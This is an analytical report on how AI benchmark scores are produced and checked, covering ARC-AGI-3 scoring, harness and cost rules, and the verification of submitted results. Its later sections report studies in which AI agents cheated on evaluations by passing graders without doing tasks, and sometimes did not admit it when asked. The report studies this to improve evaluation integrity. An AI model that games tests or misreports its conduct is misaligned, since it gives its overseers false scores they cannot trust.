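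Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize has since made the rule easier. At launch in March 2026, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper uses the median of the players who finished the level. If five people finished in 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 actions, the human figure rises from 12 to 15, and the score for a system that takes 15 actions rises from 64% to 100%.

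The April rule also gives some credit for beating the human figure, up to a ratio of 1.15, so a fast level can make up for a slow one. The paper's formula squares this ratio, which allows a score of up to 132% on a level, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. Either way, a game's total can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

Even under the easier rule, a typical person scores far below 100%. ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of its ten testers completed it, and the median excludes people who gave up on a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the testers' records that the average person scored 48% on the public games.

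Only actions that change the game count toward the score, so a system can think for an hour, write notes or test a plan in a simulation between moves without penalty. A harness with better memory or tools can therefore raise the score by replacing moves with computation, and the score doesn't show how much computation that took.

### ARC Prize's minimal harness

ARC Prize planned to give every model the same minimal setup in its official tests. A short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win. The model gets no tools from ARC Prize, and its whole reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave notes for itself.

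ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence, but a harness can also contain much of its designer's intelligence. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A more subtle harness might contain advice that suits ARC-AGI-3 games in general, such as which tools to use. Chollet argues that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a truly general system shouldn't need special help either.

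ARC Prize also cites a test, from before the launch, of a harness that researchers at Duke University developed on three public games. The harness let a model search its own game history with Python code. On a version of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success with a hand-built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. The Decoder likewise described TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar.

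But TR87 isn't one of the three games the paper says the researchers worked on. If that list is complete, both games were new to them, and the harness worked almost perfectly on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. The Duke team's entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, dated twelve days before the launch, gives a score of 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even if the harness got full marks on the three development games, it must have averaged about 43% on the other 22. The score is self-reported, and the team may have seen more games by then. Still, it suggests that a harness can help with many games its designers didn't have in mind.

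The argument about human help doesn't depend on this test. If one developer's engineers spend six months on a harness and another's spend a week, the gap between the two scores partly reflects the engineers' work. Using the same harness for both models removes that difference in effort.

Testing models under the same conditions doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because they may react differently to those conditions. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that ARC Prize changed the wording of its common prompt after GPT and Gemini models responded to the original differently from other models. The way the harness handled memory caused a much bigger argument.

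### GPT-5.6 Sol and its discarded reasoning

OpenAI's models did badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, 2026, reached 7.78%. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 set a new record of 30.16%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the testers had time to test only one of the model's reasoning settings.

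On July 29 OpenAI published its own explanation of Sol's low score. Its models reason in private before they reply. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, this reasoning stays in the conversation for the model to use later. ARC Prize's harness discarded it after every action. Sol still had its past moves and short notes, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each turn.

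The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 screen takes 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 screens, and fewer if the model wrote long notes. By the end of a 300-move game, the harness would have deleted most of the record of the model's play.

OpenAI changed both settings. *Retained reasoning* carries the model's private thinking from one turn to the next. *Compaction* replaces a long conversation with a summary, so the model can lose details but keep the rules it has discovered. With both switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect, so its figures don't show which setting helped more.

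The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores come from different games:

| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 7.78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | ARC Prize's | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with both settings | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | 30.16% |

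OpenAI's "tripled" is correct for the two public scores. A reader who starts from the better-known 7.8%, which is Sol's semi-private score, would think the settings had raised the score almost fivefold. It is also unclear whether Sol would have beaten Opus 5 on the semi-private games with those settings. Its score there would have been about 22% if the settings had multiplied it by the same factor, or about 33% if they had added the same 25 points.

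Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones with the same harness, as did Opus 4.8 (4.9% against 1.4%). Both results fit the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which says the public games are intentionally easier, but contradict ARC Prize's current testing policy, which says they are harder. Unless ARC Prize has changed one of the sets, the policy is probably wrong, and models will probably score lower on the hidden games than on the public ones.

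ARC Prize first replied that its official scores used a standard approach without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then accepted general settings that OpenAI had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use, though he still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

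Chollet's reply was consistent with his objection to hand-built harnesses, because a system that summarises long conversations for millions of ChatGPT users contains no advice about grid games. But ARC Prize had planned to use one harness for everyone, and Chollet's rule would require at least two.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize did this with GPT-6 Astra. It called the common version the *Standard harness*. The other, the *Provider Adapter harness*, used OpenAI's features for retaining reasoning and compacting conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. The scores below are for the semi-private games.

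| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results for each harness, and they come from different effort settings. At max effort, the adapter added 35.9 points. The small differences between the adapter scores mean little because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

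With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. The difference could be chance, or the harness may have caused it. With private reasoning switched off, a model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may reason in private and lose that reasoning after each move.

If the setting in the bottom row turns private reasoning off, the adapter had almost none to retain, yet the score was still 61.5 points higher than with the Standard harness. This suggests that much of the gain came from better handling of the long conversation. Switching on one feature at a time would test this directly.

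With the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve.

ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code to help them.

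Many reports, including one by the technology site TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a large gain over Sol. To find out how much the adapter would have helped Sol, ARC Prize would have to run Sol with it on the semi-private games.

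After these tests, ARC Prize said it would report results from both harnesses, clearly labelled. Its *Results* page still gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. The same column lists GPT-5.6's 7.78%, from the Standard harness, and GPT-6's 99.95%, which matches the adapter result. Later scores include 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96.37% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and, on November 17, 100.00% for GPT-6.2. Readers can't tell from this page how much of the 24-point difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol comes from the models.

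### Full marks on the public games

Outsiders had reached 100% before Astra, but on the 25 public games. The community leaderboard accepts any general-purpose, reproducible system, and its ARC-AGI-3 scores are self-reported. These are some of the entries from 2026:

| Entry | What the harness does | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho (July) | Keeps one conversation per game and can have a second agent build a testable model of the rules | 100.0% | $2,986 |
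| Retrodict (July) | Checks each guess about the rules against all recorded moves before acting on it | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 (July) | Writes the game's rules as a Python program and plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| DreamTeam (May) | Divides the work among six agents with shared files | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw (May) | Gives a general agent memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |

The first three entries take advantage of the fact that thinking doesn't count against their score. Once a system has written a program that behaves like the game, it can try a hundred moves in the program and make only the best one in the game. OpenClaw could also run code but scored 5.2%, so access to tools isn't enough for a high score. ARC Prize itself entered OpenClaw, two months before the leading entries appeared. The leaderboard doesn't list which model each system used, so newer models may account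 for some of the difference.

These scores don't show that the July systems could already match Astra on the hidden games. The systems' designers could study the public games, watch their systems fail and adjust the harness, as entrants could in the Kaggle contests with a public leaderboard. ARC Prize illustrated this by entering a "Human Intelligence Harness" with as much human knowledge built in as possible, which scored 95.3%.

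A system can also use notes from an earlier attempt. In August, the software company Agno reported a score of 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set with GPT-5.6. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, explains that the agent had played the same games before and kept a manual for each one. Without the manuals, it scored 96.15%. One of the three runs with the manuals scored only 94.81%, so a single run can easily be off by a few points.

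The manuals helped other models far more. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33% when it started from nothing and 96.42% with GPT-5.6's manuals. Grok 4.6 went from 37.40% to 89.31%. This is useful to a company that wants a cheap model to learn from an expensive one. But ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system handles an unfamiliar game, and the manuals gave these models the rules in advance. Bedi states these conditions plainly and adds that the hidden games are harder. A headline with only "100% on ARC-AGI-3" would omit both points.

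Other companies' claims are harder to interpret. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* advertises the harness its customers already use. ARC Prize lists the same score for GPT-6. Outsiders can download only the public games, so unless ARC Prize ran the test, Strands' score comes from those games and isn't comparable with the GPT-6 entry.

### Equal conditions or each model's own

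ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare providers. If two models are given the same screens and memory limits, the difference between their scores is easier to attribute to the models. ARC Prize can also read the notes a model carries forward, but not OpenAI's retained reasoning. It also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes.

OpenAI objects that few people use its models under those conditions. It trains them to rely on their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature. A test that removes the feature will underestimate what a customer gets, and may lower one company's scores more than another's. Part of the July dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to OpenAI's models, which lacked features that Anthropic's interface already had. If so, even the official comparison did not test the models under equal conditions.

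OpenAI recommends that people who compare models rely on tests that use its preferred settings. OpenAI would benefit if they did, but the advice is also reasonable for someone building an agent on its service. TNW objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. That objection is too strict, because the adapter uses documented features that any paying developer can switch on, so they are part of what OpenAI sells.

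When providers use their own settings, Chollet's rule requires that any feature they use be available to all customers and not developed with ARC-AGI-3 in mind. Anyone with an account can check the first condition, but the second is much harder to verify. A company could try ten ways of summarising long conversations, choose the one that did best on the public games and release it to everybody. The feature might help ordinary users too, but its ARC-AGI-3 score would probably overstate how much.

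The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. ARC Prize expects commercial models to adopt the best general ideas from harness research, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. Researchers first produced this reasoning from outside the model, and OpenAI later built the technique into o1. A test with a basic harness can therefore still measure the effect of techniques that were first developed outside the model.

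Reporting both scores is the best approach so far. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, and the adapter score is better for estimating what Astra can do in an OpenAI product. A developer who compares its own model's adapter score with a rival's Standard score, as many reports did with Astra and Sol, is comparing a model that has its memory with one that doesn't.

### What a run may cost

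ARC Prize's testing policy caps evaluations at $10,000 per run, with no exceptions for semi-private runs. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, or 2.6 times the limit. All twelve runs in the table above exceeded it, and the cheapest cost $17,332. The twelve runs cost about $358,500 in total at list prices, but ARC Prize may have paid less because it accepts free credits from developers.

Astra wasn't the first model to exceed the $10,000 limit. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* put the cost of Sol's full test at max effort close to $20,000. In September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* said, beside a description of the two harnesses, that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000. The policy still stated the limit in November. ARC Prize may have failed to update a rule it wrote for cheaper tests. But it sets the same limit for outsiders who want their own systems verified, so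 enforcing it only for them would be unfair.

If ARC Prize had stopped at $10,000 and marked the remaining games wrong, Astra would have scored about 24% with the Standard harness and 53% with the adapter, assuming that every game cost the same and that Astra's points were spread evenly. The same model would then have four different scores on the same games, depending on its harness and budget.

Whether a run meets a limit in dollars also depends on the developer's prices. ARC Prize uses public retail rates, so if OpenAI halved its prices, the 99.9% run would cost about $9,400 and fall under the limit without any change to the model. Reporting the number of tokens as well would let readers distinguish greater efficiency from a price cut.

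More thinking can make a run cheaper. Astra's max-effort run was the cheapest with both harnesses, probably because a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request. ARC Prize found 167 cases across public and semi-private games in which Astra solved a game with both harnesses at the same effort setting. In those cases, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were 3.66 times as fast. This comparison excludes games that Astra solved with only one harness.

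Paying people to play cost much less than running Astra. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's best Standard run cost about $475 a game and its best adapter run $342. ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity for a person's brain would cost 0.067 cents per game, but that figure isn't comparable with a retail price, which has to cover the developer's hardware, staff and profit.

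ARC Prize limits actions as well as money. To save costs, it stops a system that has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. In the earlier example, where a person needed 10 actions and the system needed 100, it would stop the system after 50. ARC Prize considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes more than five times as many actions as a human needs would earn less than 4%.

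That is true of the level itself, but the system also has to finish it to reach the later levels, which are worth more. Suppose a system needs 60 actions instead of 10 to work out the first of five levels, then matches the human figure on the other four. Without the limit, it would score about 93%. If ARC Prize ends the whole game at the limit, as its wording suggests, the system scores zero. This may be rare, since ARC Prize deliberately makes the first level of each game easy. But when it happens, a system that learns slowly and would then play well gets the same score as one that never works out the game.

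## Checking submitted results

ARC Prize lists self-reported scores after only a light review and warns that it can't confirm them. One example is Tycho's 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize verifies a few exceptional entries by running their code on hidden tasks. Some other maintainers also read the full record of a run, with every message the system wrote and every tool it used.

| Level of checking | What the maintainer does | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
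|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant's own report | Lists the stated score | Nothing, unless outsiders repeat the test | Mistakes, invented scores and the choice of the luckiest run |
| Light review | Looks over the entry and its settings | Missing code or changed limits | Scores that the code can't reproduce |
| Rerun | Runs the entry, preferably on hidden items | False scores and tuning to public items | Items that the system passed without solving |
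| Rerun with inspection | Also reads the full record | Many of the passes that involved cheating | Cheating that reviewers don't recognise |

Checking the settings of a run can uncover problems that the score alone cannot show. In September 2025 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench found that OB-1, the agent at the top of their leaderboard, had run with the wrong time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 returned to first place after its developer resubmitted it with the correct limits.

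### A submission to ARC Prize

Suppose a small team has written a program that scores 54% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and wants a verified score. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the entry goes through these steps:

1. The team submits its work on GitHub, and ARC Prize adds it to the community leaderboard after a light review.
2. ARC Prize's board decides whether the claim is exceptional enough to verify, and can ask its academic panel for a second opinion. The team must publish everything needed to run the program, not only a downloadable model.
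3. Staff audit the code to make sure that it follows the rules, doesn't log sensitive information and doesn't contact unknown services.
4. Staff open the team's Kaggle notebook, swap in the semi-private tasks and start it with one click. The notebook may use rented computers but has to set them up by itself. It must finish within 12 hours and spend no more than $10,000.
5. ARC Prize compares the semi-private score with the public one. It accepts the result if they differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3.

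If the program scores 50% on the semi-private tasks, it fails the last step by one point, which could easily be bad luck. There are 120 semi-private tasks, so the score of a program that can solve half of all such tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Even if its public score were exactly right, its semi-private score would fall outside the three-point range about half the time. For a program with a true score of 95%, this would happen about one time in seven. These figures treat the tasks as a random sample. ARC Prize matched the two sets for difficulty, which should reduce the variation somewhat.

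The rule is too lenient at low scores. One community entry, a-evolve, reported 12.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, so it would meet the 15-point condition even if it scored zero on the hidden ones. The rule works best against large gaps, such as those produced by a program that replays memorised solutions. In other cases, readers would learn more if ARC Prize published both scores, since a team's tuning to the public tasks doesn't make its semi-private score wrong.

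ARC Prize chooses which commercial models to test, and requires the provider's API to earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company earning that much from customers is under pressure to build a model that works well generally. This is a weak safeguard, because a large company can please its customers and also train on ARC puzzles.

### Deadlines and penalties

The policy also makes it harder for a developer to hide a low score. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of completing a test if the model is already public, and within 30 days of release if it is not. Other rules keep sponsors and staff with conflicts of interest out of publication decisions. A developer could still test an unreleased model, dislike the score and never release the model, and ARC Prize would then have no deadline for publishing the result.

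If ARC Prize suspects that someone has targeted its hidden tasks or manipulated a result, it investigates. The board then recommends a response after hearing from the academic panel. ARC Prize can remove the score, announce publicly that it was invalid and ban the entrant, permanently if necessary. These penalties should deter a company that expects to submit more models. But ARC Prize has to detect the violation first, and it can't tell from a rerun whether, for example, a provider kept the tasks from an earlier test and trained on them.

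### Passing an item without solving it

A rerun also can't show whether an agent passed honestly, because an agent that gets past the grader without doing the task will probably do so again when the maintainer runs it. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define *evaluation cheating* as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it. The definition concerns the validity of the score, so it applies whether or not the system meant to deceive anyone.

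*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models cheat on Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the system has to find a hidden string of text. Each of 22 models tried 23 puzzles of medium difficulty once under each of three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a plain rule against it, and a list of forbidden actions with a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. This made 1,518 runs in total.

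One study audited every run. A language model read each run's record, and a program searched it for suspicious patterns. The language model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved. One model did almost nothing in one condition, so the study excluded its 23 runs and analysed the other 1,495.

With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of runs but solved only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of the 23 puzzles, so they would have tied on an ordinary leaderboard, but Claude solved 8 of them cleanly, compared with 15 for GPT-5.5.

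The results of Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that cheating does not explain the whole difference between 41.5% and 26.1%, although they attribute all of it to cheating. They marked a pass as cheated if the record contained an attempt to cheat, whether or not the attempt had helped. When they added the plain rule, the total number of passes by the 21 models with valid results in both conditions barely changed (from 205 to 204), while clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Models had apparently been cheating on many puzzles that they could solve without cheating.

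Cheating may raise weaker models' scores more. In *CTFusion* (2026), which used similar puzzles, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 14.44% to 9.44% when the researchers used a version of the agent meant not to cheat.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. Hamin and Edelman give CAISI's lower bound for successful cheating as 0.3% of all runs, and Kouremetis and colleagues cite an April 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues that found it in 3.4% of passes (16 of 464). The July rate is 15.4% of all runs (78 of 506), about fifty times CAISI's lower bound, and 37.1% of passes, about eleven times the April study's rate.

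Some of the remaining difference comes from what each study counted. Stein, Brown and colleagues looked for confirmed use of a solution or tampering with the tests, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues also counted attempts. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common than successful ones. The models differed too. CAISI searched records it had collected earlier for other purposes, and the only models it caught successfully cheating on Cybench were o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest in its collection. Its reviewers checked each reported case by hand but may have missed others.

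The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested five models on its own cybersecurity tasks, and all five attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models didn't reliably admit to cheating when testers asked about their conduct, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A maintainer therefore can't skip the inspection and just ask the system whether it cheated.

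### Cheating outside cybersecurity

Security puzzles may encourage rule-breaking because they ask a system to break into things. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, including mathematics, creative writing, protein design and board games. In most tests, the wording makes clear that the agent should do the work itself, and the researchers plant an opportunity to cheat. Finding the opportunity doesn't count against the agent, but trying to use it does.

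Overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Each rate is an average over the ten categories, one of which measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion, so it is not the share of runs with cheating. The tests were also designed to tempt the agent, and cheating may be much rarer on an ordinary benchmark.

A maintainer can't use an agent's cheating rate on CheatBench to decide whether to inspect its runs, because the rate can vary widely with the task and the harness. GPT-6 Sol had a rate of 0% in software engineering and 100% in creative writing. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% with its developer's harness and 96.6% with a general one (both figures exclude the category about users' opinions). Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

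### What to do with a cheated run

When reviewers find cheating, the maintainer has to decide how to count it. This decision made a very large difference when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

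| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol would have solved none of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes that those tasks were no harder for Sol than the ones it attempted honestly. It also removed all the data on several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

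The Cybench study shows how wrong these assumptions can be. In its 23 runs with no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 puzzles without cheating, cheated and passed on 11, and cheated but still failed on 4. It scores 35% if cheating counts as failure and 83% if cheated passes count as successes. If the 15 runs with cheating are excluded, it scores 100%, because it solved the puzzle in all 8 remaining runs. With the plain rule against cheating, it solved 20 of the 23 puzzles, or 87%. With the harsher warning, it solved 14.

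Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance. The difference between 8 and 20 is much larger, so counting cheating as failure clearly underestimated what Claude could do. For a ranking, counting it as failure is still the best of the three treatments, because developers then gain nothing from an agent that cheats. A maintainer who wants to know what the model can do should state the rules clearly and test the model again.

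METR's report also had a weakness that ARC Prize's policy is meant to prevent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

Readers can't judge how a maintainer handled such cases if they see only the final score. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants the maintainer to publish, alongside each score, how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what was done about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the maintainer should report a separate score for it.

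Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but he says it disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how it was vetted.

Most of this trail concerns the benchmark's items, so it would help a reader discover that a test was faulty. Detecting an agent that cheated to pass a sound test requires records of the runs.

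The Holistic Agent Leaderboard publishes such records. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues describe 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Their software logs every request to a model and its cost, and they released all the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens. They used a language model to help inspect the logs for four of the benchmarks and found agents that had looked up answers instead of working them out. After paying for the runs, they also discovered that one harness for a customer-service benchmark had leaked data to the agent, and they excluded its results.

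Shared records also let people investigate problems that nobody knew about at the time. SWE-bench keeps the logs of leaderboard entries, so when users discovered that agents could see future fixes in a project's history, they could measure the effect on old scores. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the agency learned from other evaluators' records that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it.

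### What a small maintainer can afford

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, but the total grows with every new agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800. Setting up a single benchmark could also take someone a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that reduced this to hours.

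Many maintainers cannot afford to rerun every entry. The twelve ARC-AGI-3 entries that list a cost on ARC Prize's community leaderboard total about $38,700 for the 25 public games. At the same cost per game, rerunning them on the 55 semi-private games would cost about $85,000. ARC Prize has a fund that reimburses up to $2,500 for each new verified high score.

Ganhotra's audit trail needs less computing but more expert labour. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers to cover just over a quarter of the benchmark. A small maintainer could start by publishing the checks it has already made, which takes almost no extra work.

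Terminal-Bench leaves much of the work of keeping run records to entrants, who must submit the full record of every passing attempt under the rules in its *Leaderboard Integrity Update*. The maintainers have an AI judge read every record. An attempt in which the agent cheated scores zero, though the entrant can challenge the finding. If the entrant altered the benchmark or gave the agent task-specific help, the maintainers remove the whole submission. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks with five attempts each, so an entrant whose agent passes 60% of attempts must submit 267 records. A dishonest entrant could edit the records before submitting them, and the maintainers would need to rerun at least a few attempts to find out.

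At ten minutes per record, one person would need more than six working weeks to read all 1,518 runs in the Cybench study. Reading a random sample takes much less time and shows whether there is a serious problem. If 15% of runs contain a cheated pass, 20 random records will include at least one about 96% of the time. But if the rate is 0.3%, even 100 records will include no cheated passes about 74% of the time.

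AI judges can read every record, but they make mistakes. The judge in the Cybench study often missed cheating in records of more than 100 messages, and the average record had about 111. Cheating may also become harder to detect in future. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring.

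A maintainer that keeps its test items hidden can't publish the full records without revealing the questions. CAISI suggests sharing the records for a representative subset of tasks. Outsiders could then check how the maintainer judges cheating, but would have to trust that it applied the same standard to the unpublished records.

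## What a published score supports

A program that solves 60 of ARC-AGI-2's 120 private tasks scores 50%. As a record of that run, the figure is exact. As an estimate of how the program would do on new tasks of the same kind, it has a standard error of

√(0.5 · 0.5 / 120) ≈ 4.6 points,

so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 41% to 59%. An organiser who hands out prizes only needs the record. A researcher deciding which method to build on needs the estimate.

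In the 2025 contest, NVARC beat the ARChitects by 24.03% to 16.53%. The standard errors are about 3.9 and 3.4 points. The difference between the scores has a standard error of about 5.2 points, so two equally good programs would finish at least 7.5 points apart about one time in seven. NVARC earned first prize, but the result alone is only moderate evidence that its method was better.

The teams all faced the same tasks, but that calculation assumes each faced its own random set. A better comparison uses only the tasks that one program solved and the other didn't. Suppose program A solves 60 tasks and program B solves 54. If they disagree on only ten tasks and A wins eight of those, equally good programs would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. If they disagree on 40 and A wins 23, the figure is 43%. The headline scores are 50% and 45% in both cases. Readers need task-by-task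 results to tell the two cases apart, but the maintainer of a hidden test has a good reason to withhold them.

Rerunning a program averages out the variation between its runs, but only adding tasks can reduce the chance error from the maintainer's choice of 120 tasks. ARC Prize would need 2,500 tasks to bring the standard error of a 50% score down to one percentage point.

### ARC-AGI-2 under different rules

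The table compares ARC-AGI-2 scores from a contest, ARC Prize's tests of commercial models, and a developer. The o3 figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the late-2025 figures from Chollet and colleagues, and the GPT-5.6 score from ARC Prize's results page.

| System | Date | Tasks | Score | Cost per task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | Semi-private | 2.9% | $2.52 | ARC Prize tested the commercial model |
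| NVARC | November 2025 | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 | Contest entry, offline, about $50 of computing per run |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | Probably semi-private | 31% | $0.81 | Baseline for the next row |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | Late 2025 | Probably semi-private | 54% | $31 | ARC Prize verified the result |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with Poetiq's harness | Late 2025 | Not stated | Close to Gemini's | About $60 | Poetiq's own figure |
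| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Semi-private | 92.5% | "Negligible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge | ARC Prize tested the commercial model |

The two Gemini rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same model. Their scores differ by 23 points, nearly four standard errors, so Poetiq's harness almost certainly helped. It also cost 38 times as much per task, and the table doesn't show how well Gemini could have scored in a simpler harness with the same budget.

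The o3 and GPT-5.6 scores are also comparable, because ARC Prize tested both models on its semi-private tasks. They show that OpenAI's models became far better at these tasks in 15 months, but not how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from practice on ARC material. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 93.8% in November 2026, are less than two tasks apart, so their scores don't support ranking one above the other.

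NVARC and plain Gemini are harder to compare. They probably solved different tasks, and NVARC ran offline on limited hardware. Even if the two sets of tasks are equally hard, chance would produce a gap of seven points or more between equally good systems more than one time in five. The costs aren't directly comparable either, because NVARC's covers only the computing for the run and Gemini's is a retail price.

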